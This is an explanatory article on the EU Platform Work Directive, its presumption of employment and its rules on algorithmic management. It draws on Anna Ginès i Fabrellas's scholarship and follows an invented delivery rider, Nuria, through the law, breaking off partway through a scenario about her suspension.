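# Anna Ginès i Fabrellas on the EU Platform Work Directive

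## Platform work, the EU directive and the work of Anna Ginès i Fabrellas

Anna Ginès i Fabrellas is a labour law scholar at Esade, a business and law school in Barcelona, and directs its Institute for Labor Studies. Since at least 2018, Ginès i Fabrellas has written about people who get their work through an app and take their instructions from software. In October 2024, the European Union adopted a law on this subject, Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work. An EU directive sets a result that every member state must achieve by writing its own national rules, a step called transposition. The deadline for transposing this directive was 2 December 2026, and most states missed it.

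Platform work is paid work arranged through an app or website that matches workers with customers. Some of it is done entirely online, such as labelling small batches of data for a distant company. The better-known kinds, such as food delivery, ride-hailing and cleaning, are done in streets and homes. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million. Most people who do platform work have another job or source of income, so these 43 million are not all full-time platform workers.

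Algorithmic management is the use of automated systems to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or sanction workers. Delivery platforms can hardly run without it, and warehouses and offices also use it.

### A delivery rider's shift

On some meal delivery platforms, riders book shifts in an app days in advance. The software gives riders with the best scores first choice, so a rider with a poor score may find the busy Friday hours gone. Simet and Bacciarelli recount that in 2020 a court in Bologna found that a system of this kind at Deliveroo unlawfully penalised workers by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

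A delivery rider logs in and waits until an order appears on the phone with a restaurant, an address and a fee. Software, rather than a dispatcher, chose the rider and calculated the fee. The rider is formally free to decline. But drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch, where Simet and Bacciarelli work, that they took rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts.

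While the rider cycles, the platform tracks the phone's position and can compare the trip with the time it expected. The customer's rating afterwards can affect how the platform assigns the next round of slots, and a low enough average can lead it to close the account. Platforms call this deactivation, but for someone who lives on the income it is hard to distinguish from being fired. The systems also make mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third reported at least one deactivation by an algorithm, and nearly half of those later had their names cleared.

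A manager would once have handled every step of that evening. The recitals (the numbered reasons that open an EU law) in the EU's *Directiva (UE) 2024/2831 del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2024) list the functions that automated systems now take over: allocating tasks, pricing them, fixing hours, giving instructions, evaluating work, granting incentives and imposing worse treatment. According to the recitals, workers often do not know which personal data the systems use or how their own behaviour affects the outcome, and have nobody to ask. Ginès i Fabrellas calls it "algorithmic insecurity" when workers cannot tell what the algorithm rewards or punishes.

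### What self-employed status costs

Platforms usually treat riders as self-employed contractors, but European labour law ties most of its protection to the employment relationship. An employed rider has a minimum wage where the law sets one, paid holidays, sick pay, and some protection against dismissal, such as notice and a reason that a court can examine. A self-employed rider may earn nothing for an hour without orders, and a broken wrist means weeks without income unless the rider has bought insurance. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) describes a trade union gathering in Nicosia in September 2025, where a rider earning €8 to €10 an hour before tax said that the company would pay nothing after an accident.

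The figures from France are worse. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux. Once they had paid their costs, these workers were left with under €4 for each hour worked, when the minimum wage was roughly three times as high. Over half said they had gone at least one whole day in the previous year without eating properly because they lacked money. Two cities don't represent the whole EU, but *Unpredictable and non-transparent working conditions?* (2023), a study of riders in six EU countries, also found weak rights and poor information about those rights. The problems were worst among the solo self-employed.

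This does not mean that all self-employment in platform work is a sham. The directive's recitals acknowledge that platform work can offer an easy way into the labour market, extra income and some choice of hours. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, estimates that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status. If that is right, a law that only corrected wrong statuses would not change how the software affects the other four in five.

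The two problems also make each other worse. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)762* (2021), algorithmic management conceals subordination and control. A rider with no visible boss looks independent. Courts in several member states have looked past the contract, found that platforms directed and controlled the work, and reclassified the workers as employees, but only in individual lawsuits.

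### The two parts of the directive and whom they protect

The directive has two main parts. The first is a presumption of employment, which concerns only a worker's employment status. It treats the worker as an employee once certain facts are shown, unless the platform proves otherwise. The second part regulates algorithmic management by setting out what data a platform may process, what it must explain, and where a human must be involved. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes these rules as the EU's first duties of algorithmic transparency.

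Most of the directive's rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed. The EU treaties provide separate powers to legislate on workers' conditions, which covers only people in an employment relationship, and to protect personal data, which covers anyone whose data a company processes. A freelance courier's location is as much personal data as an employee's. The directive's recitals therefore extend the provisions on algorithmic management that relate to personal data to people without an employment contract. A rider who fails to prove employment, or does not want it, keeps those rights. The exceptions, such as the platform's health and safety duties, cover employees only.

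The directive defines platforms more narrowly than everyday speech does. The company must use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to organise work by individuals, and that work must be an essential part of the service. The definition excludes sites that only publish advertisements from cleaners, and services whose main purpose is to share or exploit assets. The recitals give short-term accommodation rental as an example of the latter, so press accounts of the directive are misleading when they list Airbnb beside Uber and Bolt. The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the company is based.

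### From the 2021 proposal to adoption

The European Commission consulted employers' organisations and trade unions in two rounds, but they could not agree to negotiate a solution between themselves. The Commission then drafted a law. Its *Propuesta de Directiva del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2021), here the 2021 proposal, reached the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 9 December 2021. The Council and the European Parliament had to accept the same text.

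That took almost three years, mostly because of disagreement among the governments. The Council did not settle its negotiating position until 12 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation. Negotiators for the two institutions reached a first provisional deal on 13 December 2023, but too few governments would back it, although Eunews' *Riders, never again fictitious self-employment* (2023) had reported it as the end of the matter. The negotiators reached a second deal on 8 February 2024, which also stalled.

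The Council's voting rules allowed a few countries to hold up the directive. It needed the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35 percent of the population between them could block it, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. France and Germany had most of the population they needed to block it but still required two partners, which in February 2024 were Greece and Estonia. Those two stopped blocking it on 11 March, as Wray (2024) describes in *Is the Platform Work Directive a win for workers?*, and France and Germany no longer had a blocking minority.

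The method for deciding who is an employee was the mechanism at the centre of the law. Parliament and Council each had their own, and Wray notes that both had to give it up to reach agreement. The final text leaves much of the presumption's design to national law. Even with these concessions, the agreement surprised many insiders, according to Social Europe's *‘Gig’ workers in Europe*, coming only weeks before the legislative window closed for the June elections.

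Parliament approved the text on 24 April 2024 and dealt with a corrected version on 17 September, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Council adopted it on 14 October. No government voted against it, and only Germany abstained, because its coalition was split. The directive is dated 23 October 2024 and entered into force on 1 December, giving the member states two years to write it into national law.

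### Transposition by December 2026

Most member states did not transpose the directive within the two years allowed. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged member states to transpose it "swiftly, fully and effectively", but The Brussels Times' report of its statement, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), does not name the states that had done so. The available count comes from journalists. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported for the news site EUobserver that all but four states had missed the date. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian summary of the same reporting, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia.

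That number should be read with caution. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three states, not including Lithuania. The Lithuanian law may have come at the last moment, or the two counts may be based on different criteria. A state can also meet the deadline with a law that transposes the directive badly, which only the Commission or a court can establish.

Haász reports that about ten more states had finished consultations or published work plans, that Malta and Cyprus already had laws granting employment status to platform workers, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. Spain is not among the four, although its Riders' Law of 2021 already presumes that delivery riders are employees. France's labour minister conceded in advance that the country would be late. Germany and Denmark were among eight states that had not published a draft.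 In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe how the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's federal states, pressed the government to produce one. The Bundesrat also suggested making food delivery platforms employ their riders directly instead of through subcontractors. Stawiska reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

The delay directly harms the rider from the Friday shift. A directive does not normally give one private party a claim against another, so the rider cannot simply sue the platform under the directive if the state is late in putting it into national law. The pressure has to be on governments, and the Commission can take a late state to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Spain had to pay €6.8 million, plus €19,700 a day, over a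 directive on work-life balance.

### Ginès i Fabrellas's work and its dates

Ginès i Fabrellas studied workplace injury law before she turned to platforms. According to Esade's *Anna Ginès i Fabrellas*, her doctorate at Pompeu Fabra University, on compensation for accidents at work and occupational disease, won a prize. Red Leonardo, a network of Spanish grant holders, lists an early research project of hers on crowdsourcing, on-demand hiring and zero-hour contracts.

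*Diez retos del trabajo en plataformas digitales para el ordenamiento jurídico-laboral español* (Ginès i Fabrellas, 2018), an article from that period, discusses the challenges that platforms pose for Spanish labour law. It describes very short jobs, done by people who are formally self-employed, replacing work that employees used to do, and calls the result a flight from labour law. At a round table reported by Esade, Ginès i Fabrellas made the same complaint more bluntly, saying that in most cases the platform economy eludes the protection that labour law normally gives.

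Ginès i Fabrellas sets out her position most fully in the 2020 book *El trabajo en plataformas digitales. Nuevas formas de precariedad laboral* ("Work on digital platforms: new forms of precarious employment"). It argues that platforms such as Uber and Glovo direct their workers through algorithms, so existing employment law already fits them and no new category of worker is needed. She also proposed some adjustments. Part-time contracts would give workers some security. Platforms would pay at least the proportional minimum wage for the time workers spend connected and available, however few orders came in. Companies could report the days worked to the social security system at the start of the following month, so that riders could keep choosing their own hours. This last proposal addresses a common objection from platforms, that employment would end flexibility.

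Two later projects extend beyond platform work. LABORAlgorithm, funded by Spain's science ministry, covers profiling and automated decisions in employment generally. Esade's *DigitalWORK* (2025) describes a project on fair and transparent digitalisation of work, which Ginès i Fabrellas leads with Raquel Serrano Olivares of the University of Barcelona. The institute's outreach list, published by Esade, also includes a piece titled *Do riders have the right to know the algorithm?* and a January 2021 interview headlined with the prediction that the Riders' Law would not prevent precarious work on platforms.

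The 2018 article, the book and the interview all came before the 2021 proposal for the directive, so none of them gives Ginès i Fabrellas's view of the proposal or the final text. The two projects are about algorithms and digital work rather than the directive itself. Readers can compare arguments from these works with the directive's provisions, but the comparison is their own inference, not a judgement made in the works. For example, the book argues that riders should be paid while they wait, but that is an argument about wages, and the directive sets no wage.

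## When a platform worker is presumed to be an employee

Spanish law defines an employee as someone who voluntarily does paid work on another's behalf, within the other's organisation and under their direction. In the 2018 article on the challenges of platform work, Ginès i Fabrellas concedes that riders and drivers don't obviously fit this definition. They choose when and how much to work, bring their own bicycle or car, pay their own costs and are paid by the job, which normally points to self-employment. She still concludes that they are employees, because the platform controls both how they work and their access to customers.

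### Control through scores and incentives

Much of the evidence about control comes from labour inspectors. In Valencia in December 2017, they found that Deliveroo's riders had to declare their availability for fixed shifts, and that the company then assigned the shifts, not always as riders had asked. A rider could change a shift only by swapping with another rider. Deliveroo had expelled some riders for not connecting at the assigned time, and it used location tracking to tell riders how to deliver faster.

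Customer ratings can make a platform's recommendations binding in practice. Uber recommended that its drivers dress professionally, open the door for passengers and switch off the radio or play soft jazz. Drivers were formally free to ignore this. But passengers could read the recommendations and came to expect that standard, and their ratings in effect let them supervise the drivers, because Uber reserved the right to disconnect those with low scores.

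In October 2021, Ginès i Fabrellas went further at a European Trade Union Institute conference in Brussels, claiming that algorithmic management means "a higher degree of control" than workers in non-digital jobs experience, Brave New Europe reported. The 2018 evidence shows that indirect control is real control, but it does not establish this stronger claim because it does not compare a rider with, say, a warehouse picker whose employer times every item. The comparison is not necessary to argue for employee status, because the legal test is only whether there is enough control.

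### Who owns the customer

The phrase "for another's account" refers to who runs the business and takes its risks. Ginès i Fabrellas regards access to the market as essential to this question. The rider owns a bicycle, but the business depends on the app, the brand and the records of who orders what and when, which all belong to the platform. The platform also sets the price, collects the money and uses those records to predict demand and draw riders to busy areas.

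A rider cannot build a business alongside platform work. A plumber who does a good job may be hired again by the same household, but at the conference Ginès i Fabrellas pointed out that platforms forbid workers to pursue opportunities outside the app with contacts made through it. The 2018 article acknowledges that an exclusivity clause is compatible with an ordinary job and proves little by itself, but argues that this one matters because it cuts the worker off from the market.

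An Australian tribunal in 2017 and a Paris labour court in 2018, both cited in the article, disagreed. They decided that employment was ruled out when workers chose their own hours, used their own equipment and covered their own costs. Ginès i Fabrellas also accepts that people can be genuinely self-employed if the platform only provides a meeting place and leaves the terms to the two sides. According to the article, the dividing line is thin and each case needs its own analysis.

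### Why labour law should not adapt to the platforms

Some scholars would put platform workers in a third category between employment and self-employment. Britain has one, called "worker", with some employment rights but no protection against dismissal without cause. Ginès i Fabrellas objects that a category made for platforms would protect companies whose advantage comes from avoiding labour costs. It would also encourage other companies to copy them, since outsourcing through an app would become clearly cheaper than employing people directly. At the 2021 conference the objection was that labour law should not adapt to a business model "based on eluding that labour relationship".

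Ginès i Fabrellas does want labour law to change, by widening the definition of an employee. The 2018 article ends by suggesting that technology may create work that nobody directs, done by people who still depend economically on one company. It proposes that economic dependence should then replace legal subordination as the test of who is an employee. That would be a much bigger reform than adding a third category of worker, and the directive does not attempt it.

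### The 2021 proposal: two signs out of five

The European Commission published its proposal about six weeks after the conference. The text circulated by the Council of the EU listed five signs that a platform controls the performance of work. Any two of them triggered the presumption of employment. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Platform workers*, the Commission chose the five signs in light of existing national practice.

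An invented example shows how the test would have worked. Nuria, a rider for the delivery platform Saltamesa, works most Friday and Saturday evenings under a self-employed contract.

| Sign of control in the 2021 proposal | What Saltamesa does | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Determines pay or sets an upper limit on it | Calculates a fee for each order, which riders cannot change | Yes |
| Sets binding rules on appearance, conduct towards customers or performance of the work | Recommends a clean jacket and a greeting, with no penalty in the contract | Disputable |
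| Supervises the work or checks its quality, including electronically | Tracks the phone and collects customer ratings | Yes |
| Restricts the freedom to organise one's work, such as choosing hours, refusing tasks or using substitutes | Allows refusals, but each one lowers the score that decides who books shifts first | Probably |
| Restricts building a client base or working for others | Allows work for rivals, but bans private deliveries to customers met through the app | Probably |

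Nuria would not have had to argue about the jacket, because pay and supervision would already have been enough for the presumption to apply. If the jacket had mattered, the 2018 argument about Uber's advice would have helped her, since a recommendation that customers enforce through ratings is hard to ignore. A court could still have rejected this argument because the proposal required "specific binding rules".

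A translation website that checks the quality of translations but lets translators set their own prices, choose their clients and work for anyone else might show only one sign. The presumption would then not have applied, although a translator could still have tried to prove employment in the ordinary way.

Even with two signs present, Saltamesa could have tried to rebut the presumption by proving that Nuria was self-employed under national law, but the presumption would have stayed in force during the proceedings. Nuria could also have contested it if she preferred self-employment, and Saltamesa would have had to supply the relevant information.

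### Article 5 of the final directive

Article 5 of the final directive presumes employment where there are "facts indicating direction and control". It does not list those facts. National law, collective agreements and practice determine what they are, with consideration to the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. A platform that disagrees must prove that the relationship is not employment as the member state defines it.

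Nuria therefore has to do more at the start than she would have under the 2021 proposal. She must find out what counts as direction and control where she works, then show facts that fit. The fee formula and the tracking may be enough, or she may also need to show that she loses shifts when she refuses orders. The recitals help with this last point because, under them, a platform can exert control through punitive measures or "adverse treatment or pressure" as well as directly. Under Article 4, the facts to consider include the use of automated systems to organise work, whatever the contract calls the relationship.

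Once Nuria has shown enough for the presumption to apply, the burden of proof moves to Saltamesa. This matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the court cannot tell whether riders could really send a substitute or the app made that impossible in practice. That doubt now counts against Saltamesa, whereas in an ordinary claim it would count against Nuria, who has to prove her case. The recitals justify this on the ground that platforms have a complete view of the facts, particularly of their own algorithms. Courts must also be able to order platforms to disclose evidence, including confidential information.

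The presumption operates in court or administrative proceedings about a worker's status, so it does not make anyone an employee automatically. Nuria can start these proceedings, and so can her representatives where national law allows. A national authority that thinks a platform has misclassified someone must also act. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) has written a guide for unions with a chapter on triggering the presumption and a template text for recruiting people who suspect that their self-employment is bogus.

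The presumption does not apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a state chooses to include them. Nuria could therefore be recognised as an employee in a claim for holiday pay but still have to prove her status without the presumption in a dispute over social security contributions. For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

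### The same rider in different countries

Several countries already had presumptions of employment before the deadline. Konstantinos Zografidis compares them in *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive*, a 2025 Wolters Kluwer commentary on Article 5. Portugal required two of six signs of employment. Belgium listed eight and required any three, or two of the last five. Spain's rule covers only delivery platforms and uses general criteria of organisation, direction and control.

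The Dutch presumption applied to anyone who had worked for another person for three consecutive months, either weekly or for at least 20 hours a month. It did not mention control. If Nuria rode every weekend in Rotterdam for three months, that might be enough for the presumption to apply. Greece had a similar rule, but it required nine months of work done personally and wholly or mostly for one employer, so it could exclude her if she split her evenings between Saltamesa and a rival.

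Greece also had the opposite presumption, treating platform workers as self-employed if their contracts gave them certain freedoms. According to BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, these included the rights to refuse jobs, choose hours, work for other platforms and use substitutes. Saltamesa's contract could grant all these rights while its scoring system penalised riders who used them.

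Zografidis considers the Greek rule incompatible with the directive and expects it to become unenforceable once the deadline passes. That may be too optimistic if a rider sues a private company in a country that has not transposed the directive.

### Employers' objection to a single rule

BusinessEurope criticised the 2021 proposal as a "one-size-fits-all solution to a very nuanced issue". Its best argument was that two signs would have been enough to presume employment even if everything else pointed to self-employment, whereas the EU's Court of Justice looks at all the circumstances before deciding that someone is a worker. The platform could then overturn that presumption only through litigation, and might have to pay social contributions while the case was pending. BusinessEurope wanted non-binding criteria or, failing that, a requirement of at least three signs out of five.

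The European Commission's figures support the view that platform workers' situations vary. In a memorandum, the Commission estimated that 28 million people worked through platforms in 2021 and that up to 5.5 million of them were at risk of misclassification. It described most people whose platforms treat them as self-employed as genuinely autonomous. A 2025 study for the European Labour Authority quotes a stronger Commission statement, that most of those 5.5 million are likely to be misclassified, but the large majority of platform workers are still outside that group.

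Ginès i Fabrellas's argument partly answers this objection. It depends on what a particular platform does, so it is unlikely to affect a site that only introduces translators to clients. Varied work is a good reason to examine the facts rather than trust a contract that the platform wrote. But the argument does not show that two signs are enough to presume employment. A platform that sets a maximum price and collects ratings meets the 2021 test, even if its workers keep their customers and build their own businesses. By the 2018 article's reasoning about the market, those workers might well be self-employed.

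The employers also warned of job losses. BusinessEurope cited a Copenhagen Economics study for Delivery Platforms Europe, an industry group. The study found that an EU-wide policy removing flexible work could push 250,000 couriers out of delivery. BusinessEurope also cited Geneva, where a change in delivery workers' employment had reduced demand for restaurant deliveries by an estimated 42 percent through higher fees and longer waits.

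The figure of 250,000 is based on the assumption that flexibility disappears, which employee status does not by itself require. Ginès i Fabrellas tries to preserve flexibility with her proposals for part-time contracts. The Geneva figure is harder to dismiss. A legal argument that riders are employees can be right even if customers then order fewer meals, but it does not include an estimate of how many riders would lose work.

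BusinessEurope's preferred compromise was to reverse the burden of proof without a presumption. At the 2021 conference, the French MEP Leïla Chaibi called this only "better than nothing", because workers would still have to go to court. Brave New Europe reports that it was one of three options then under discussion, and it fell well short of the full presumption that unions wanted. The final directive is closer to this compromise than either side's language suggested. Someone still has to open proceedings and show facts before the burden of proof shifts, although labour authorities can now do so without waiting for the worker to act.

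### Aloisi's warning about a narrow directive

Antonio Aloisi, a labour law scholar at IE Law School in Madrid, told the same conference that a directive confined to employment status would be a "failure". Aloisi argued that almost all courts already recognised platform workers as employees, so making those cases easier would not be a significant achievement. Aloisi added that platforms were good at rewriting their terms to get around rulings, and would have years to do so while the EU negotiated the law and member states transposed it. Aloisi wanted the directive to cover algorithms, discrimination and safety as well.

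The directive became broader than that, since it has a chapter on algorithmic management. But Aloisi was right about how long it would take. More than five years passed between the warning and the transposition deadline.

Ginès i Fabrellas's case for employee status does not by itself answer this objection, because an employed rider can still have a score that nobody explains. The argument does help with evasion, because it is not limited to the most visible forms of control. If Saltamesa abolished shift booking and stopped penalising refusals, it would still own the customer base and the data and set the price. Those facts would still count heavily towards employment under the 2018 argument, but after those changes Nuria might lose her claim under a national test limited to direction and control.

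The European Commission expected platforms to change their practices to avoid reclassification, and counted this as a benefit because genuinely self-employed workers would gain independence. The benefit depends on how much control platforms actually give up. A rider who can refuse a badly paid order without consequences has gained something even if she remains self-employed, but a new clause in her contract gives her nothing if the app still sends the best orders to riders who never refuse.

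### The objection that each state sets its own test

Zografidis criticises the final text for telling states to create an effective presumption without saying what would make it effective. A presumption is useful when it lets someone prove an easy fact instead of a difficult one. If a country requires Nuria to prove that Saltamesa sets her pay, controls her hours, punishes refusals and bars substitutes, she has probably already proved that she is an employee, so shifting the burden of proof then helps her very little.

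This criticism also applies to lists like the one from 2021. It is nearly the opposite of BusinessEurope's complaint that two signs were too easy to show, but both can be right because some signs are easier to prove than others. Anyone with the app can show that the platform fixes the fee and tracks the phone. A hidden penalty for refusing orders is much harder to prove, and proving it nearly decides the case.

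Zografidis would prefer that every platform worker be presumed an employee unless the platform proves otherwise, as the European Parliament had proposed. A state may still do this, because the directive sets only minimum standards. It could also choose signs that are easier to prove, or add facts such as the length of the relationship. Social Europe warned in 2024 that governments already close to the platforms might be more lenient. Zografidis adds that companies organising purely online work could favour workers in countries with weak presumptions. Delivery platforms cannot do that so easily, because their couriers have to work in the city where the meals are delivered.

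The compromise can be defended. Zografidis concedes that the alternative was probably no directive, and that the member states' concepts of an employee are already very similar. The Court of Justice can decide whether a national presumption is effective enough, and the Commission must review the question by December 2029, although a rider in a country with a weak rule may wait years for either to help.

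Ginès i Fabrellas's work gives national courts a way to read "direction and control" as including scores, incentives and advice backed by ratings, and the directive's recitals support that reading. The work cannot make a reluctant government adopt it, however, and it starts from the Spanish definition of an employee. Her argument about the market has also lost some support in EU law. The 2021 list included restrictions on building a client base, close to what she had described at the conference, but Article 5 does not mention clients. Whether Nuria can rely on Saltamesa's ban on private deliveries therefore now depends on the country where she rides.

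## Data limits, information and human control of automated decisions

Nuria could win employee status and still not know why Saltamesa's app offers her fewer shifts than last month. Ginès i Fabrellas took up this problem while Spain's government, unions and employers were negotiating the Riders' Law. The unions wanted workers to have a right to know the algorithm, and the employers replied that it was a trade secret. In Esade's *Do riders have the right to know the algorithm?*, she argued that the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gave workers much of what they needed.

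### What workers could already ask under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An exception covers decisions necessary to enter into or perform a contract. Ginès i Fabrellas reads this exception broadly, as allowing companies to fully automate hiring, promotion and task allocation. A court could be stricter about what is "necessary", since a human dispatcher can also assign a delivery. Even under the exception, workers can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

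Workers also have a right to information under Article 14. The company must tell them that it makes automated decisions, and explain the logic involved and the likely consequences. For platform work, Ginès i Fabrellas takes this to mean the variables that decide tasks, time slots, pay and disconnection, the weight of each variable, and what happens to workers who do not meet the required standards. She does not think it includes the code, which may be a trade secret and which riders could not understand anyway.

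Saltamesa might therefore have to tell Nuria that punctuality makes up 50 percent of her score, refused orders 30 percent and customer ratings 20 percent, and that riders below 60 points risk suspension. It could keep the program itself secret.

### Algorithmic insecurity and software bought from others

Ginès i Fabrellas (2021), in *El tiempo de trabajo en plataformas*, describes how people work when they lack this information. They learn roughly what the platform measures from experience and from talking to colleagues, but platforms often change the metrics without telling anyone. Workers then log in and accept orders against their own interests, because a refusal might reduce next week's income. She calls this algorithmic insecurity, a term from a 2019 conference paper by Alex Wood and Vili Lehdonvirta.

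Better information would remove only part of the insecurity. The same article also attributes unpredictable income to platforms keeping more people connected than the orders require. Riders earn nothing while they wait, even if they know every weight in the formula.

In Esade's *Opening the black box* (2026), Ginès i Fabrellas notes that many companies buy their algorithms and so lack full information about how they work. A right to ask the employer about an algorithm is of little use if the employer does not understand it. She concludes that companies should be required to understand the systems they use and to share that knowledge with workers' representatives.

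### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's Court of Justice has since decided what companies must explain under the GDPR, in a case unrelated to work, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and invoked trade secrecy for the rest. The score it disclosed to her, however, suggested that her credit was very good.

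The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this requirement. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

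A company that withholds information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case. The EU Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The ruling supports Ginès i Fabrellas on the main point, that workers can claim an intelligible account of the logic but not the code. It gives her less support on weights, which the court did not expressly require. The facts also show that weights can be useless by themselves, because the customer knew about the "equal weighting" and still could not understand her score. Saltamesa might help Nuria more by telling her that she would have kept her place in the queue with four refusals instead of nine than by giving her a percentage, though the percentages would be more useful for planning the next month.

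Spanish labour lawyers had disagreed about whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation or only to general information. In *Normativa europea sobre inteligencia artificial* (2024), a special issue of the Spanish labour law journal Labos, Eva María Blázquez Agudo argued for a right to an explanation that goes further than information. In *Los derechos de información y consulta frente a la dirección algorítmica* (2025), Peña Moncho proposes ending the debate by recognising the right in law. The book came out the month after the ruling, which settles much of the question for fully automated decisions.

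It does not settle the question for decisions in which a person takes part, which Potocka-Sionek (2024), in *Gestión de algoritmos. El caso del trabajo en plataformas*, considers the typical case. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted drivers for the ride-hailing app Ola access to their fraud scores and earnings profiles. But the court did not treat Ola's system for detecting irregularities as fully automated, because staff contacted passengers as part of the process.

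Ginès i Fabrellas points out the same limit in *Sesgos y discriminación algorítmica* (2024), slides for a trade union course held a month after the directive's adoption. She still calls the directive a proposal there, and credits it with covering all automated decisions and with providing information beforehand and an explanation afterwards. The notes are brief, but they are about the directive itself, whereas the argument about variables and weights was about the GDPR.

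### Data that platforms may not use

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* applies its main rules on algorithms to systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers. Its coverage of systems that only support decisions is its most important addition to the GDPR. If Saltamesa's software recommends a suspension and a manager clicks "approve", Nuria has the same right to information and an explanation as if the software had acted alone.

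Article 7 bans some uses of data altogether, from the start of recruitment and whatever the worker's employment status. Automated systems may not:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or on private conversations
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or a strike
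- infer characteristics such as health, ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identify someone by comparing biometric data, such as a face, with a database

Saltamesa may therefore track Nuria's phone during a delivery but not on her way home after she logs off. It may not scan the riders' group chat for talk of a strike. A daily selfie check is a harder case if the app compares the selfie only with Nuria's own stored photo, because the ban concerns searches in a database of people.

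The 2021 proposal instead had a general rule that platforms could not process data unless it was "intrinsically connected to and strictly necessary" for performing the contract. Potocka-Sionek prefers the final directive's list of specific bans because they are easier to apply. But a general rule could also have covered kinds of data that nobody thought to list. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation still limits the processing of such data, though it is more open to dispute. Under the directive's recitals, platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their data, since someone who depends on the app cannot freely refuse.

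Article 8, which was not in the proposal, treats this kind of data processing as high-risk. A platform must seek the views of the workers and their representatives before it can complete the data protection assessment the GDPR requires.

### What the platform must tell workers

Article 9 requires platforms to disclose nearly the same information that Ginès i Fabrellas had argued the GDPR requires. Platforms must disclose the categories of data and the "main parameters" behind automated decisions, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the outcome. They must also give the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. The word "main" leaves some room to omit minor variables, but the duty to disclose relative importance is clearer than anything in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

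Platforms must give workers a concise written version by their first working day, and a detailed one if they ask. Job applicants must get information about the systems used in recruitment before it begins. Platforms must tell workers about changes that affect working conditions before introducing them, which addresses her complaint about metrics that change without notice. If Saltamesa decides to double the weight of refused orders from 1 June, it must tell Nuria before then.

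Article 9 of the directive also lets workers ask for the information it lists without specifying which personal data they want to see. Potocka-Sionek describes a Dutch case in which Uber successfully demanded that drivers specify this data, which is difficult for people who do not know what the company collects.

The Directive makes no exception for software bought from another company, so a platform that cannot state the main parameters of its system is in breach. It should get that information from the supplier before signing the contract. The Court of Justice similarly held in *Dun & Bradstreet* that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining an automated decision.

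Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them, or have the platform send them directly to a rival. The Commission omitted this right from its 2021 proposal because it thought the burden on platforms, especially small ones, would be too great. The rival may not give the old ratings any weight, however.

### Human monitoring and decisions about accounts

An explanation of one decision rarely reveals discrimination. Ginès i Fabrellas argues that algorithms trained on biased data produce biased decisions, and that opacity makes the bias hard to detect. In her slides, she recommends statistical evidence, such as differences in outcomes or error rates between groups. Nuria cannot produce this evidence from her own score because it requires everyone's scores, which Saltamesa has.

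Article 10 requires platforms to monitor how automated systems affect workers and to evaluate these effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or switching it off. The 2021 proposal did not expressly mention discrimination in this provision.

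Potocka-Sionek welcomes that addition but finds the monitoring too weak. Two years is a long time between evaluations of software that changes quickly, and requiring an evaluation of every new system would have been better. The platform also evaluates itself, and no outside auditor checks whether its corrections are adequate. The monitoring does not cover job applicants, although discrimination often happens during hiring.

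Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract, so platforms can no longer rely on the GDPR's contract exception to automate these decisions. The article also covers "any other decision of equivalent detriment", though Potocka-Sionek regrets that it covers only the three kinds of decision listed. If Saltamesa left Nuria's account open but stopped sending her orders, she could argue that this was equivalent to a suspension.

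### Nuria's suspension in March 2027

Suppose Nuria's country has transposed the directive correctly. She has flu on the last weekend of February 2027 and misses two booked shifts. Her score falls from 74 to 58, below Saltamesa's limit of 60.

| Date | What happens | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The software recommends suspension and an employee approves it | A human being must take the decision |
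| Wednesday 3 March | The suspension takes effect | Nuria must have written reasons by this date |
| Friday 5 March | Nuria speaks to Saltamesa's contact person and requests a review | The contact person must be able to discuss the facts and reasons |
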